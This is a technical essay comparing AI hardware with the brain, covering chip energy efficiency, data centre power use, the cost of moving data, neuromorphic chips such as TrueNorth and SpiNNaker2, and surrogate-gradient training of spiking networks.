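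All of that was reasonable for simulating neurons, but ordinary neural networks turned out to tolerate rounding errors much better. Each unit adds up so many products that small errors largely cancel, and training can adjust the weights to make up for some of the rest. Engineers dealt with the build-up of errors by multiplying in short formats and keeping the running totals in longer ones, and this once-rare skill became an ordinary part of designing AI chips.

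A matrix unit is a grid of small multipliers that computes a block of a matrix product at once. An ordinary unit fetches an instruction and its inputs for every few multiplications, while a matrix unit fetches a row of numbers once and uses each of them many times, which leaves more of the chip's power for arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units made chips about ten times faster.

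Manufacturing also continued past the expected stopping point, to generations that chipmakers label 7, 5 and 3 nanometres. These labels no longer match the size of any part of a transistor, and the critical dimension, the length of the gate, has shrunk far less than they suggest. Hasler and Marr may therefore have been about right on the physics, but chipmakers kept saving energy by changing the transistor's shape and packing transistors closer together. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits the growth in speed to rising transistor counts, other improvements in manufacturing, and designs specialised for AI.

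Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that energy efficiency doubles about every two years, while its earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated every three. At 40% a year, chips would need about 41 years to close a millionfold gap with the brain, or about four years to close a fourfold one.

It would be risky to assume that chip efficiency will keep improving at its recent pace. In 16-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip does up to 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, and its Rubin chip is specified at 2.2 trillion. That is a gain of only about 60% in four years, so much of the recent progress must have come from using numbers with fewer bits. Rubin already goes down to 4 bits, which leaves little room to go lower.

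### Paying for the electricity

In 2015 the American government and chip industry both called for computers as energy-efficient as the brain. The White House's *A Nanotechnology-Inspired Grand Challenge for Future Computing* asked researchers for a machine that could learn from data, solve unfamiliar problems and "operate with the energy efficiency of the human brain". It reported that many experts thought physical limits would stop transistors from ever combining the brain's abilities with its low power. It called for research beyond the standard computer architecture and projected that many of the necessary breakthroughs would take a decade or more.

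The officials treated the brain's abilities and its efficiency as a single goal. AI companies separated the two, building transistor-based systems that learn from data and solve unfamiliar problems but are far less efficient than the brain. The experts' prediction still holds, because no transistor chip has matched the brain on both, but capable AI did not require the brain's efficiency.

The officials pointed to *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015), a Semiconductor Industry Association report that came out of a March 2015 workshop in Washington. Energy-efficient sensing and computing headed its list of research needs, and it said advanced processors were running into limits from overheating. *Running Out Of Energy?*, in Semiconductor Engineering, describes the report's starkest projection, that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the whole world produces.

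That projection multiplies the expected growth in computing by a benchmark energy per bit, so it shows how much efficiency would have to improve rather than forecasting what would happen. The report was also a trade body's appeal for federal research money. The projected date is still 14 years away. For comparison, Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts electricity use by the world's data centres at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the global total.

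Since then, AI companies have simply bought more power. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, a 2026 summary from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that data centres' electricity demand rose 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%. Applied to the 2024 data centre total, that growth gives about 485 terawatt-hours for 2025. Demand from AI-focused data centres grew even faster. The IEA expects data centre demand to double by 2030 and the AI-focused part to triple, although the energy used per AI task is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

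The largest sites have grown much faster than the total. Epoch AI measures their computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 held the record with 100,000. By December 2025, the record was 470,000, held by a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Meta's Prometheus raised it to 760,000 in May 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest in the world.

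The only power figure that bears on a recent record holder is second-hand. The technology website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle, then the largest data center, at 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. A one-gigawatt data center draws as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten. Capacity therefore grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by about 2.3, so efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate from chip specifications. Most of the growth in the largest sites comes from using more electricity rather than from greater efficiency.

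Companies could do this because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. If the New Carlisle site ran at 1.1 gigawatts for a year, it would use 9.6 terawatt-hours. At the average American price, which has been between 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $1.4 to $1.9 billion, about 4 to 6% of the cost of the site. Large buyers usually pay less. Doubling a chip's efficiency at the same price would therefore save only a few percent of the construction cost each year, whereas a chip twice as fast is worth far more. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity, even if they must build gas turbines to get it. xAI used turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Getting power quickly is harder than paying for it, and a later section covers whether electricity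 will limit AI in the coming years.

### Does the comparison leave out training?

People often compare the energy of a single chatbot reply with that of a 20-watt brain, and critics object that this ignores the energy used to train the model. Ostrovsky's figure of about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of that training energy. A brain uses 0.6 watt-hours in 108 seconds, probably less time than most people would take to write a careful reply. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical text query. Agents that work on long tasks use much more.

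Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would use about 100 gigawatt-hours at the H100's best 16-bit efficiency. The real total must have been higher, because no training run reaches peak speed and the rest of the data centre also needs power. The run therefore used at least as much energy as 28,000 human brains use in their first 20 years, at 3.5 megawatt-hours each. Experiments use additional energy. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computation that OpenAI and two Chinese developers used for research and development.

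However, a company trains a model once and then copies it, whereas each person has to learn from scratch. ChatGPT has around a billion weekly users. Spread over that many people, 100 gigawatt-hours of training energy comes to 100 watt-hours each, enough to run a brain for five hours. Including experiments might raise this to about a day. Developers use this energy again for every new model, though the share per user would still be small. But the brain's 20 watts covers learning, perception and movement at once, and nobody knows how much energy evolution used to produce a brain that learns so quickly.

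The objection is a good argument against the claim that AI already matches the brain's energy efficiency. It doesn't affect the power wall, which concerns the energy of one arithmetic operation, because a multiply-accumulate (MAC) takes the same energy in training as in answering a question.

### Power and the three tests

Power was an obstacle for Hasler and Marr's own approach, and much of that obstacle remains. They had portable devices in mind as well as brain-sized machines. They proposed a $2 chip that would do 10 tera-MACs per second on 1 milliwatt. At Rubin's efficiency, the same work takes about 2 watts, or 2,000 times as much. They also proposed a chip for tablets and laptops that would do 500 tera-MACs per second on 50 milliwatts. At Rubin's efficiency, that would take about 100 watts, which is too much for a tablet. A digital machine that does the roadmap's 10²⁰ MACs per second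 on 20 watts is even further off.

Power did not limit AI as a whole, because AI does not have to run on something the size of a brain or a phone. Versace and Chandler were right that AI would use a lot of electricity, and if anything their comparison to a college town was too low, but they were wrong to think that the amount would deter developers. Hasler and Marr made no such claim about AI, but their view that digital hardware could not practically reach the scale of the brain has not held up, since by their own measure a 29-megawatt site would be enough.

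Hasler and Marr measured 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose units, which has improved slowly, as they expected. The gain from their wall to Rubin is 3.6 times in 13 years, or about 10% a year. Their forecast failed because AI stopped depending on that kind of arithmetic. They also played down how far their analogue designs fell short of biology. They wrote that analogue circuits could potentially match it at 10 nanometres, but the best design they worked out, at 45 peta-MACs per second per watt, reached about a hundredth of their own figure for the brain, before counting the energy needed to move data between chips.

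## Memory, communication and large-scale hardware

The efficiency figures behind the power wall cover arithmetic alone. A machine must also store data, fetch it and pass results from chip to chip. Hasler and Marr thought these demands would decide which designs could grow to the size of a brain. DARPA had a similar worry when it launched SyNAPSE. An ordinary computer can work only as fast as it can move data between its memory and its processor, a limit that engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. A synapse, by contrast, both stores a value and applies it. "There is no Von Neumann bottleneck in nature," Modha said, according to Defense One's *DARPA seeks to mimic in silicon the mammalian brain* (2008).

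### What it costs to move a bit

To send a bit along a wire, a chip charges or discharges the wire, which takes energy E = ½CV², as switching a transistor does. The capacitance C grows with the wire's length and jumps when the signal leaves the chip, because the pins and circuit board add capacitance. The voltage V was usually higher off the chip too, and the energy grows with its square. Hasler and Marr worked out three cases with values typical of the time.

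| Journey | Capacitance | Voltage | Energy per bit | Energy per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across one chip | 1 pF | 0.5 V | 0.12 pJ | 0.12 pJ (1 bit) |
| To a neighbouring chip | 10 pF | 2.5 V | 31.3 pJ | 31.3 pJ (1 bit) |
| Across a circuit board | 80 pF | 2.5 V | 250 pJ | 2,000 pJ, or 2 nJ (8 bits) |

An event is one spike, and a single bit can signal it between neighbouring chips. Many neurons share the same wires across a board, so each spike travels as an address of at least eight bits that identifies the neuron that fired. The chart's caption gives 2 nJ as the energy for one bit, but the capacitance and voltage show that this figure covers the whole address. Leaving the chip multiplies the energy by 250, a factor of 10 from capacitance and 25 from voltage.

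The same calculation applies to ordinary arithmetic. Hasler and Marr considered a signal-processing chip that used 0.25 milliwatts to perform a million 32-bit multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per second. For each MAC, the chip read two numbers from a nearby memory chip and wrote one back, 96 bits in all. Moving this data used 3.1 milliwatts, about 12 times as much power as the arithmetic.

They then assumed that a brain-sized network produces 10¹² events a second, equivalent to roughly a trillion neurons each firing once a second. If every event goes to a neighbouring chip as a single bit, communication takes about 30 watts. If a separate, neighbouring memory chip holds the table of where each spike should go, every event must send an eight-bit address to that chip and receive another back. This uses 0.5 nJ per event and raises the total to 500 watts. Sending every event across a board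 would take 2 kilowatts. If communication across the board were limited to 1 watt, only 0.05% of events could travel that far.

These totals depend heavily on how often neurons fire. If 86 billion neurons each fire once every two seconds, the 30 watts falls to 1.3 and the 500 falls to 22, which is about the brain's total power use. A network that encodes its values as firing rates might need a hundred times as many spikes, and so a hundred times the power. The calculation therefore rules out only a brain-sized machine whose neurons fire often and whose memory is stored elsewhere.

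Hasler and Marr thought the brain faced the same limit. They assumed it spends 5 of its 20 watts on sending spikes, which leaves about 10 pJ per spike, a third of the energy needed to send one bit to the next chip. This is enough for the brain because spikes are rare and most travel only short distances. More than 90% of the neurons in the cortex connect to cells nearby.

### Computing where the data sits

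They proposed in-memory computing as the remedy, in which a chip does its arithmetic where it stores the numbers. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester, whose group works on such systems, says in an interview that this saves a lot of energy but restricts the algorithms the hardware can run (Scallan, 2026, *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*).

Memory takes up more area per bit on a processor chip than on a dedicated memory chip, so an in-memory design that stores every synapse beside its circuits may run out of room. Hasler and Marr proposed making each synapse from a single floating-gate transistor, a charge-storing device used in Hasler's circuits and in flash memory. They expected each one to occupy about 30 by 30 nanometres at the 10-nanometre generation, so a square centimetre would hold about 100 billion.

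One roadmap rated the risk that industry would fail to produce a 10-nanometre floating-gate device as very low. But flash manufacturers stopped shrinking flat cells at around 15 nanometres and began stacking layers of larger cells instead. Stacking kept ordinary storage getting cheaper, but it did not provide the small transistor on a processor chip that the roadmap's density estimate for neuromorphic designs assumed.

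### How many chips would a cortex take?

Hasler and Marr estimated the size of a machine matching the human cortex from a 350-nanometre analogue chip that fitted about eight neurons, with their dendrites and synapses, into a square millimetre. At that density, a chip two centimetres on a side would hold 3,200 neurons. Shrinking the features to 10 nanometres would multiply that by 1,225, giving 3.9 million neurons, which they rounded down to 3 million. They concluded that 10¹¹ neurons would take 300,000 chips.

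The division is wrong. At 3 million neurons per chip, the stated 10¹¹ neurons would need only about 33,000 chips. The 300,000 chips given would hold 9 × 10¹¹ neurons, roughly enough for a cortex of 10¹².

The digital estimate of 10 to 20 million chips does fit the smaller cortex. It assumed one processor per neuron and scaled a 512-processor chip from 40 to 10 nanometres, which gives 8,192 neurons per chip.

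| Neurons in the cortex | Analogue chips | Digital chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 33,000 | 12 million |
| 10¹² | 330,000 | 122 million |

Hasler and Marr seem to have compared an analogue machine for the larger cortex with a digital machine for the smaller one, which understated the analogue advantage about tenfold. Elsewhere in the roadmap they put the ratio at 400, in line with the table. They may have meant the extra analogue chips to allow for 10,000 synapses per neuron rather than 1,000, but then the digital count should have grown too.

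They expected the analogue machine to fit on about 100 circuit boards. They doubted that anyone could build the digital one, writing that it "will have a hard time reaching the complexity of a human brain".

The world now has roughly 10 to 20 million AI processors, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres at the end of 2025. At 2.5 kilowatts of site power per processor, as in NVIDIA's design for a Rubin site, that is 12 million processors. If processors instead draw 40% of the power, at 700 watts each like an H100, it is 17 million. Manufacturing that many digital chips turned out to be possible, although many companies own them and nobody runs them as one machine.

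One processor per neuron was a very pessimistic assumption, so nobody would need that many. A neuron in the model takes 11 million MACs a second, so a processor that does one MAC per cycle at 1 GHz could in principle serve about 90 neurons. At its peak 8-bit speed, a Rubin chip could serve about 800 million, so 1,300 chips could do the arithmetic for a trillion neurons.

Moving data requires more processors than calculation does. If each of those neurons has 1,000 synapses and each synapse takes one byte, reading them all 1,000 times a second means moving 10¹⁸ bytes a second. Rubin's memory delivers 22 terabytes a second, so this would take about 45,000 processors, slightly more than NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site holds. Hasler and Marr were right that moving data would take more resources than calculating, though their chip count was far too high. Reading a synapse only when a spike reaches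 it, as event-driven hardware is designed to do, would cut the traffic about two-thousandfold.

### SyNAPSE's target and TrueNorth

SyNAPSE's long-term target was 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, within limits of one kilowatt and two litres (*IBM creates new foundation to program SyNAPSE chips inspired by human brain*, 2013). The synapse figure was meant to match the human brain, for which *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates of 60 trillion and 240 trillion. The neuron figure is about a tenth of the human number.

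Before they had the chip, Wong and colleagues simulated its design on Sequoia, the supercomputer that Hasler and Marr used as their benchmark. The simulation had 530 billion simplified neurons and 137 trillion synapses, used more than 1.5 million processor cores, and took 1,542 seconds for each second of network time. Modha calculated that a computer able to run it in real time would draw 12 gigawatts, which is 40% of the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. However, Sequoia was a general-purpose machine, and the estimate assumes no improvement on its efficiency.

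TrueNorth, a chip made by Samsung at 28 nanometres, came out in August 2014. It had a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and IBM (2014) reported that it drew 70 milliwatts when running in real time. Modha's team had promised DARPA 1,024 cores and delivered 4,096. The chip had no central clock, so its circuits worked only when spikes arrived. DARPA attributed part of the power saving to spreading data and computation across the chip, which shortened the distance data had to travel.

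The chip performed 46 billion synaptic operations per second for each watt, or about 22 pJ per operation. That is less than Hasler and Marr's 31.3 pJ for sending one bit to a neighbouring chip, even though it includes finding the synapse and delivering the result. Scientific American reported that the chip used 176,000 times less energy than an ordinary processor on a video task. But the processor was simulating the same spiking network, a job it does badly, so the ratio is a poor measure of how the chip compares with good conventional vision software. DARPA's comparison with the best traditional systems gave a factor of about 100.

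TrueNorth came close to the target on neurons and power. Ten thousand chips would supply the 10 billion neurons and draw 700 watts, but they would hold only 2.56 trillion synapses, about 40 times too few. Reaching 100 trillion synapses would take around 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts.

Even that is optimistic, because the 70 milliwatts covers only the bare chip. Modha planned a rack of 4,096 chips that would draw about 4 kilowatts, or roughly 1 watt per chip, 14 times the advertised figure. The boards, links and power supplies presumably use the extra power. At 1 watt each, the 10,000 chips would draw 10 kilowatts and the 390,000 would draw 390 kilowatts. Modha (2014), in *Archives for November 2014*, describes the planned rack, with its trillion synapses, as a "1%-human-scale" system.

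In 2008 Modha thought technology had reached the point where hardware could match the brain's density of 10 billion synapses and a million neurons per square centimetre. TrueNorth, a chip of a little over four square centimetres, had about a quarter of that neuron density but only about 60 million synapses per square centimetre, over 150 times fewer than the brain. Storage explains the shortfall. The chip had 21 transistors for every synapse, including those used for everything else on the chip.

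### Neuromorphic machines since 2014

Later systems grew mainly by adding chips. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) gives 67 million neurons as the most run on TrueNorth hardware. That took 64 chips, a sixty-fourth of the number planned for Modha's rack.

Intel built Hala Point in 2024 from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips. Zhejiang University in China followed in 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The table compares both systems with SyNAPSE's target.

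| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power | Power per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyNAPSE target | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 10,000 | 1 kW | 0.01 nW |
| TrueNorth, one chip | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | 0.07 W | 0.3 nW |
| TrueNorth, planned rack | 4 billion | 1 trillion | 250 | 4 kW | 4 nW |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | 2.6 kW (maximum) | 20 nW |
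| Darwin Monkey | 2 billion | 100 billion | 50 | 2 kW | 20 nW |

Headlines usually give the neuron count, which has risen a thousandfold since the single TrueNorth chip, but the number of synapses per neuron has fallen. Hala Point has about a ninth of the target's neurons but less than one-seven-hundredth of its synapses. Power per synapse has also risen, partly because Loihi 2 synapses can have strengths of up to eight bits, while TrueNorth's are only on or off.

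Intel designed Hala Point to keep most communication within each chip. Together, its chips can move 16 petabytes a second to and from their own memory and 3.5 petabytes a second between cores, but the links between chips carry only 5 terabytes a second, one-seven-hundredth of the bandwidth between cores. A network that sends more than a small fraction of its spikes between chips will run slowly on it.

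The largest machine, SpiNNaker2, was designed at Dresden and Manchester and instead uses small ordinary processors of the kind found in cheap electronics, linked by a network built to deliver spikes. eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* reports 48 chips to a card, 90 cards to a rack and eight racks. At 152 cores per chip, this makes 5.25 million cores. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) announced that the Dresden machine went into operation in April 2025. *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (Vogginger, 2025) reports that it can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time.

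That total assumes 1,000 neurons per core, so it depends on how simple the neurons are. It is also easy to misquote. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) credits a smaller SpiNNaker2 system with at least 10.5 billion neurons, but its roughly 650,000 cores would hold 650 million at the usual 1,000 per core. Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems of more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, and the Dresden machine can hold about half that number.

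In-memory computing has also advanced on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 a team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a 40-nanometre memory chip that stores a neural network and runs it in the same array. According to Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, the chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain in under half a second, 50 to 478 times faster than systems using NVIDIA's A100. This is a strong result for such an old manufacturing process, but the A100 dates from 2020. The test was also a single specialised task suited to the hardware, so it does not show that such a chip could run the large general networks behind current AI.

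IBM's team kept memory close to the arithmetic in its later chip, NorthPole, but gave up spikes. Kudithipudi and colleagues leave NorthPole out of their neuron counts because neurons are not its basic units. Modha's website now features a NorthPole system that runs large language models.

### What AI clusters did about the same problem

Ordinary AI chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it, and the gap has widened as arithmetic has become more efficient. Rubin uses about 0.2 pJ for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate at peak speed, but around 32 pJ, some 150 times as much, to fetch one 8-bit weight from the memory beside the processor.

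AI engineers took two approaches to this problem. The first was to reduce the energy needed to move each bit. High-bandwidth memory, which large AI processors use, stacks memory chips and connects them with thousands of vertical wires. Manufacturers then mount the stacks a few millimetres from the processor on a shared base, a technique known as advanced packaging. The short wires have little capacitance, and engineers also lowered the voltage. Hasler and Marr had noted that stacking could cut the capacitance between chips by a factor of ten, and had urged neuromorphic designers to use it. The table gives typical figures for current hardware, which vary by product.

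| Path | Energy per bit |
|---|---|
| Between two chips in one package | about 1 pJ |
| Processor to stacked memory | about 4 pJ |
| Processor to processor within a rack, over copper | about 5 pJ |
| Ordinary memory modules on a circuit board | 15 pJ or more |
| Between racks, over optical fibre | 15–20 pJ |
| *Hasler and Marr: to a neighbouring chip* | *31 pJ* |
| *Hasler and Marr: across a board* | *250 pJ* |

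The H100's memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. At 4 pJ per bit, that takes about 107 watts of the chip's 700-watt limit, and at 31 pJ it would take 840 watts. The energy efficiency of links between processors improved even more. NVIDIA's 72-processor rack of 2024 can carry 130 terabytes a second between its processors, which at 5 pJ per bit takes about 5 of the rack's 120 kilowatts. At 250 pJ it would take 260 kilowatts.

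The other approach was to move fewer bits per calculation. In a training step on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, the network applies every weight more than 500,000 times, so the software can fetch a weight once and use it on many tokens before replacing it. Keeping most traffic local also helps. Each processor in the 2024 rack can read its own memory at 8 terabytes a second and exchange data with others in the rack at 1.8 terabytes a second, but with the rest of the cluster at only a tenth of that rack speed or less. The brain also keeps most of its traffic local, and Hala Point follows that arrangement much more closely than the rack does.

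Reuse works less well when a trained model writes a reply. It produces one token at a time, and each new token for a single user needs every weight again. Companies process many users' requests together so that each weight fetched from memory is used for several of them, but there is little time for this when a reply must come very quickly. In-memory designs have most to offer here, and several companies sell chips that hold the whole model next to the arithmetic circuits. Like TrueNorth, these chips have little memory each, so a large model needs many of them. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight needs at least 300 chips. One H100, with 80 gigabytes, can hold the same model.

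### Memory and communication under the three tests

This obstacle was real for neuromorphic hardware and remains so. Designers repeatedly ended up with too few synapses, which is a shortage of on-chip memory. It is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to physics, mainly because neuromorphic projects have had far less money than AI clusters. DARPA had spent about $53 million on IBM's work by 2014, according to IBM, while the New Carlisle data centre alone cost an estimated $35 billion. Nobody has tried to build a neuromorphic machine with the budget of an AI cluster, so nobody knows how close to 100 trillion synapses one could get.

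The time and energy needed to move data did become a problem for AI as a whole, so this is the best-chosen of the roadmaps' obstacles so far. It shaped the design of every large AI chip and the layout of every cluster. It did not delay capable systems, because engineers could gradually reduce it with better packaging and software without having to eliminate it. SyNAPSE was founded on the stronger claim that the conventional architecture caused computers' trouble with the real world, but the systems that now write code and prove theorems still run on hardware that separates memory from processor.

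The forecasts did badly on timing. Manufacturers reached the 10-nanometre generation in the late 2010s, but no analogue system near the scale of a brain came with it. DARPA's original plan for SyNAPSE had five stages over six years or more, ending with a multi-chip system that could drive a robot as aware of its surroundings as a cat. The programme delivered a chip but no such robot. The industry still hopes to build brain-like hardware. In *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, Peddie (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture modelled on the brain, with the brain's 20-watt power use as the benchmark.

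## Learning algorithms for brain-like chips

When IBM finished TrueNorth in 2014, its team still needed a general way to set the strengths of the chip's 256 million synapses. The hardware roadmaps covered the power, wiring and area of such machines in detail but offered much less on training.

Hasler and Marr listed the winner-take-all network as a third kind of algorithm that brain-like circuits could run efficiently, alongside ordinary neural networks and sequence-recognising dendrites. In this network, a group of neurons all excite one inhibitory neuron, which inhibits the whole group. Only the neurons with the strongest input keep firing, so the circuit finds the largest of its inputs using few spikes. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, it needs about 1,030 MACs per update, barely more than an ordinary network.

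Hasler and Marr did not discuss learning until just before their conclusion. Other researchers had shown how ordinary artificial neurons, following simple rules, come to pick out the main patterns in their inputs. "The fundamental issue is the difficulty of making such progress with spiking neurons," Hasler and Marr wrote. Most experimenters avoided the difficulty by encoding values in a way that turned the spiking network back into an ordinary one. In their conclusion, Hasler and Marr called the search for efficient brain-like computation probably the largest hurdle, ahead of any problem in building the hardware, but they set no milestones for overcoming it.

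They calculated the power needed to load synapse strengths from outside. For 10¹⁵ synapses at 10 bits each, loading in 15 minutes would draw 10.4 kilowatts, and loading over a day would draw 109 watts. They saw this as a reason to let the machine learn its own synapse strengths, or to reload it rarely. Either schedule uses about 2.6 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a dollar. Training a network elsewhere and copying it onto the chip was therefore always affordable, and neuromorphic engineers ended up doing that.

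### Learning at the synapse

The rule that neuromorphic designers took most often from biology is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In its usual form, a synapse's strength w changes according to the gap Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one:

Δw = +A · e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving neuron fires second

Δw = −A · e^(−Δt/τ) if it fires first

A sets the size of the change, and τ, typically about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. With A = 0.01, a gap of 10 milliseconds changes the strength by 0.006, and a gap of 60 milliseconds changes it by 0.0005.

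Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse needs only the timing of spikes from the two neurons it connects, which suits a chip that keeps memory and computation together. Hasler's group built synapses that followed this rule using one transistor each, the same as synapses that could not learn, and put the extra circuitry at the edge of the array. Learning was therefore largely solved at the device level in 2013.

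The rule's weakness is that it strengthens connections from inputs that tend to come before a spike, whether or not the spike was useful. A synapse several layers from the output gets no signal that the network has misclassified an image. Networks trained this way can find recurring patterns, but they have done much worse than networks trained with backpropagation on tasks with a right answer.

### Why a spike has no useful gradient

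Backpropagation calculates how each synapse contributed to an error, but it needs the slope of every unit's output. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 below its threshold to 1 above it, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Because the chain rule multiplies slopes together, a single zero stops the error signal from passing back through that neuron.

Ordinary neural networks had the same problem decades earlier. LeCun (2019) recalls in *Deep Learning Hardware* that researchers used on/off neurons from the 1950s to the 1980s, largely because multiplication took so much computing power. Backpropagation needed neurons with graded outputs, which became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-accumulate operations per second.

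The way round it for spiking networks is a surrogate gradient. The neuron keeps its step when the network runs, but in the backward pass the software replaces the step's slope with a made-up one that is easier to use. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, used a triangle. If r is the neuron's total input, measured so that it fires when r reaches zero, then

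slope ≈ max(0, 1 − |r|)

Suppose two inputs with weights of 0.4 and −0.6 have just spiked. Then r is −0.2 and the neuron stays silent, although it should have fired. If the output is y and the loss is ½(y − 1)², the loss changes with the output at a rate of −1.

| | Slope of the step | Slope of the loss for each weight | Weights after one update (learning rate 0.25) | New r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
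| True gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and −0.6 | −0.2, still silent |
| Surrogate gradient | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 and −0.4 | 0.2, fires |

The surrogate is not the true derivative, but it moves the weights in a useful direction. It works only near the threshold, so if r had been −1.5, the triangle would have given zero and the neuron would have learned nothing from that example.

Networks that compute over time are harder to train. A spiking neuron carries its voltage from one moment to the next, so the training software has to store the network's state at every time step and work back through all the steps, and memory use grows with their number. Some researchers avoid this by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one, so that each neuron's firing rate represents a number. But an 8-bit number may take up to 255 spikes, each of which uses energy.

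### Deep learning on TrueNorth

IBM's first demonstrations for its chip, in 2012 and 2013, were custom solutions to particular problems. DARPA had started SyNAPSE partly because ordinary computers depended on algorithms that people wrote, and these custom solutions had a similar limitation. The team then turned to deep learning for a general method.

Esser and colleagues trained convolutional networks on ordinary graphics chips while applying TrueNorth's limits. Each neuron could output only 0 or 1, and each weight could be only −1, 0 or +1. Because backpropagation makes small adjustments, the software kept a hidden, precise value for each weight and changed the weight itself only when the hidden value had changed enough. Each weight took two synapses on the chip, one positive and one negative, so a core with 256 input lines could serve only 128 inputs. When a neuron had to send its output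 to several cores, the team made copies of the neuron.

The method was tested on eight standard datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its speed and power figures are for networks on a single chip.

| Task | Best conventional result | Best TrueNorth network | One chip | Frames per second | Milliwatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 91.7 | 89.3 | 83.4 | 1,249 | 204 |
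| Photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 65.4 | 65.5 | 55.6 | 1,526 | 208 |
| House numbers | 98.1 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 2,526 | 257 |
| German traffic signs | 99.5 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 1,615 | 201 |
| Company logos | 93.7 | 90.4 | 85.7 | 1,775 | 172 |
| Detecting a voice in noise | 95.0 | 97.0 | 95.4 | 1,539 | 26 |
| Speech sounds, boundaries given | 83.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 2,610 | 143 |
| Speech sounds, boundaries not given | 72.1 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 2,107 | 166 |

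On CIFAR-10, a single chip classified an image for about 0.16 millijoules but made twice as many errors as the best conventional network. Most of the best TrueNorth scores came from larger networks of up to eight chips, which the team could only simulate because the hardware to connect the chips was not ready. The power figures leave out the sensor, the conversion of images into spikes, and the traffic on and off the chip. The comparison covers only networks trained without augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images. With augmentation, the best conventional networks of 2016 passed 95% on CIFAR-10.

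Esser and colleagues concluded that the differences between neuromorphic computing and deep learning "are not fundamental". That was a fair conclusion about running a trained network, and the result was impressive because IBM had specified the chip in 2011, before convolutional networks took over computer vision. But the chip lost most of its brain-like behavior in the process, while the networks lost only some precision. The team configured every neuron to return to zero before the next image, so no information passed from one moment to the next, and the timing of spikes carried no meaning. Each neuron worked as a simple on/off unit like those of the 1950s, and all the learning was done by backpropagation on a graphics chip.

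### LeCun against the spiking networks

In May 2014, before IBM's TrueNorth chip came out, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, advised people who met claims of brain-like AI to ask for the error rate on MNIST or ImageNet, two standard image tests (FastML, *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*). He had software companies such as Numenta and Vicarious in mind, but he soon applied the same standard to chips. That August, the New York Times reported that TrueNorth had "touched off a vigorous debate" (excerpted on History of Information). LeCun thought the task IBM had chosen to demonstrate the chip would impress nobody in computer vision. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, compared TrueNorth to the first transistor and said it would need many generations before it could compete.

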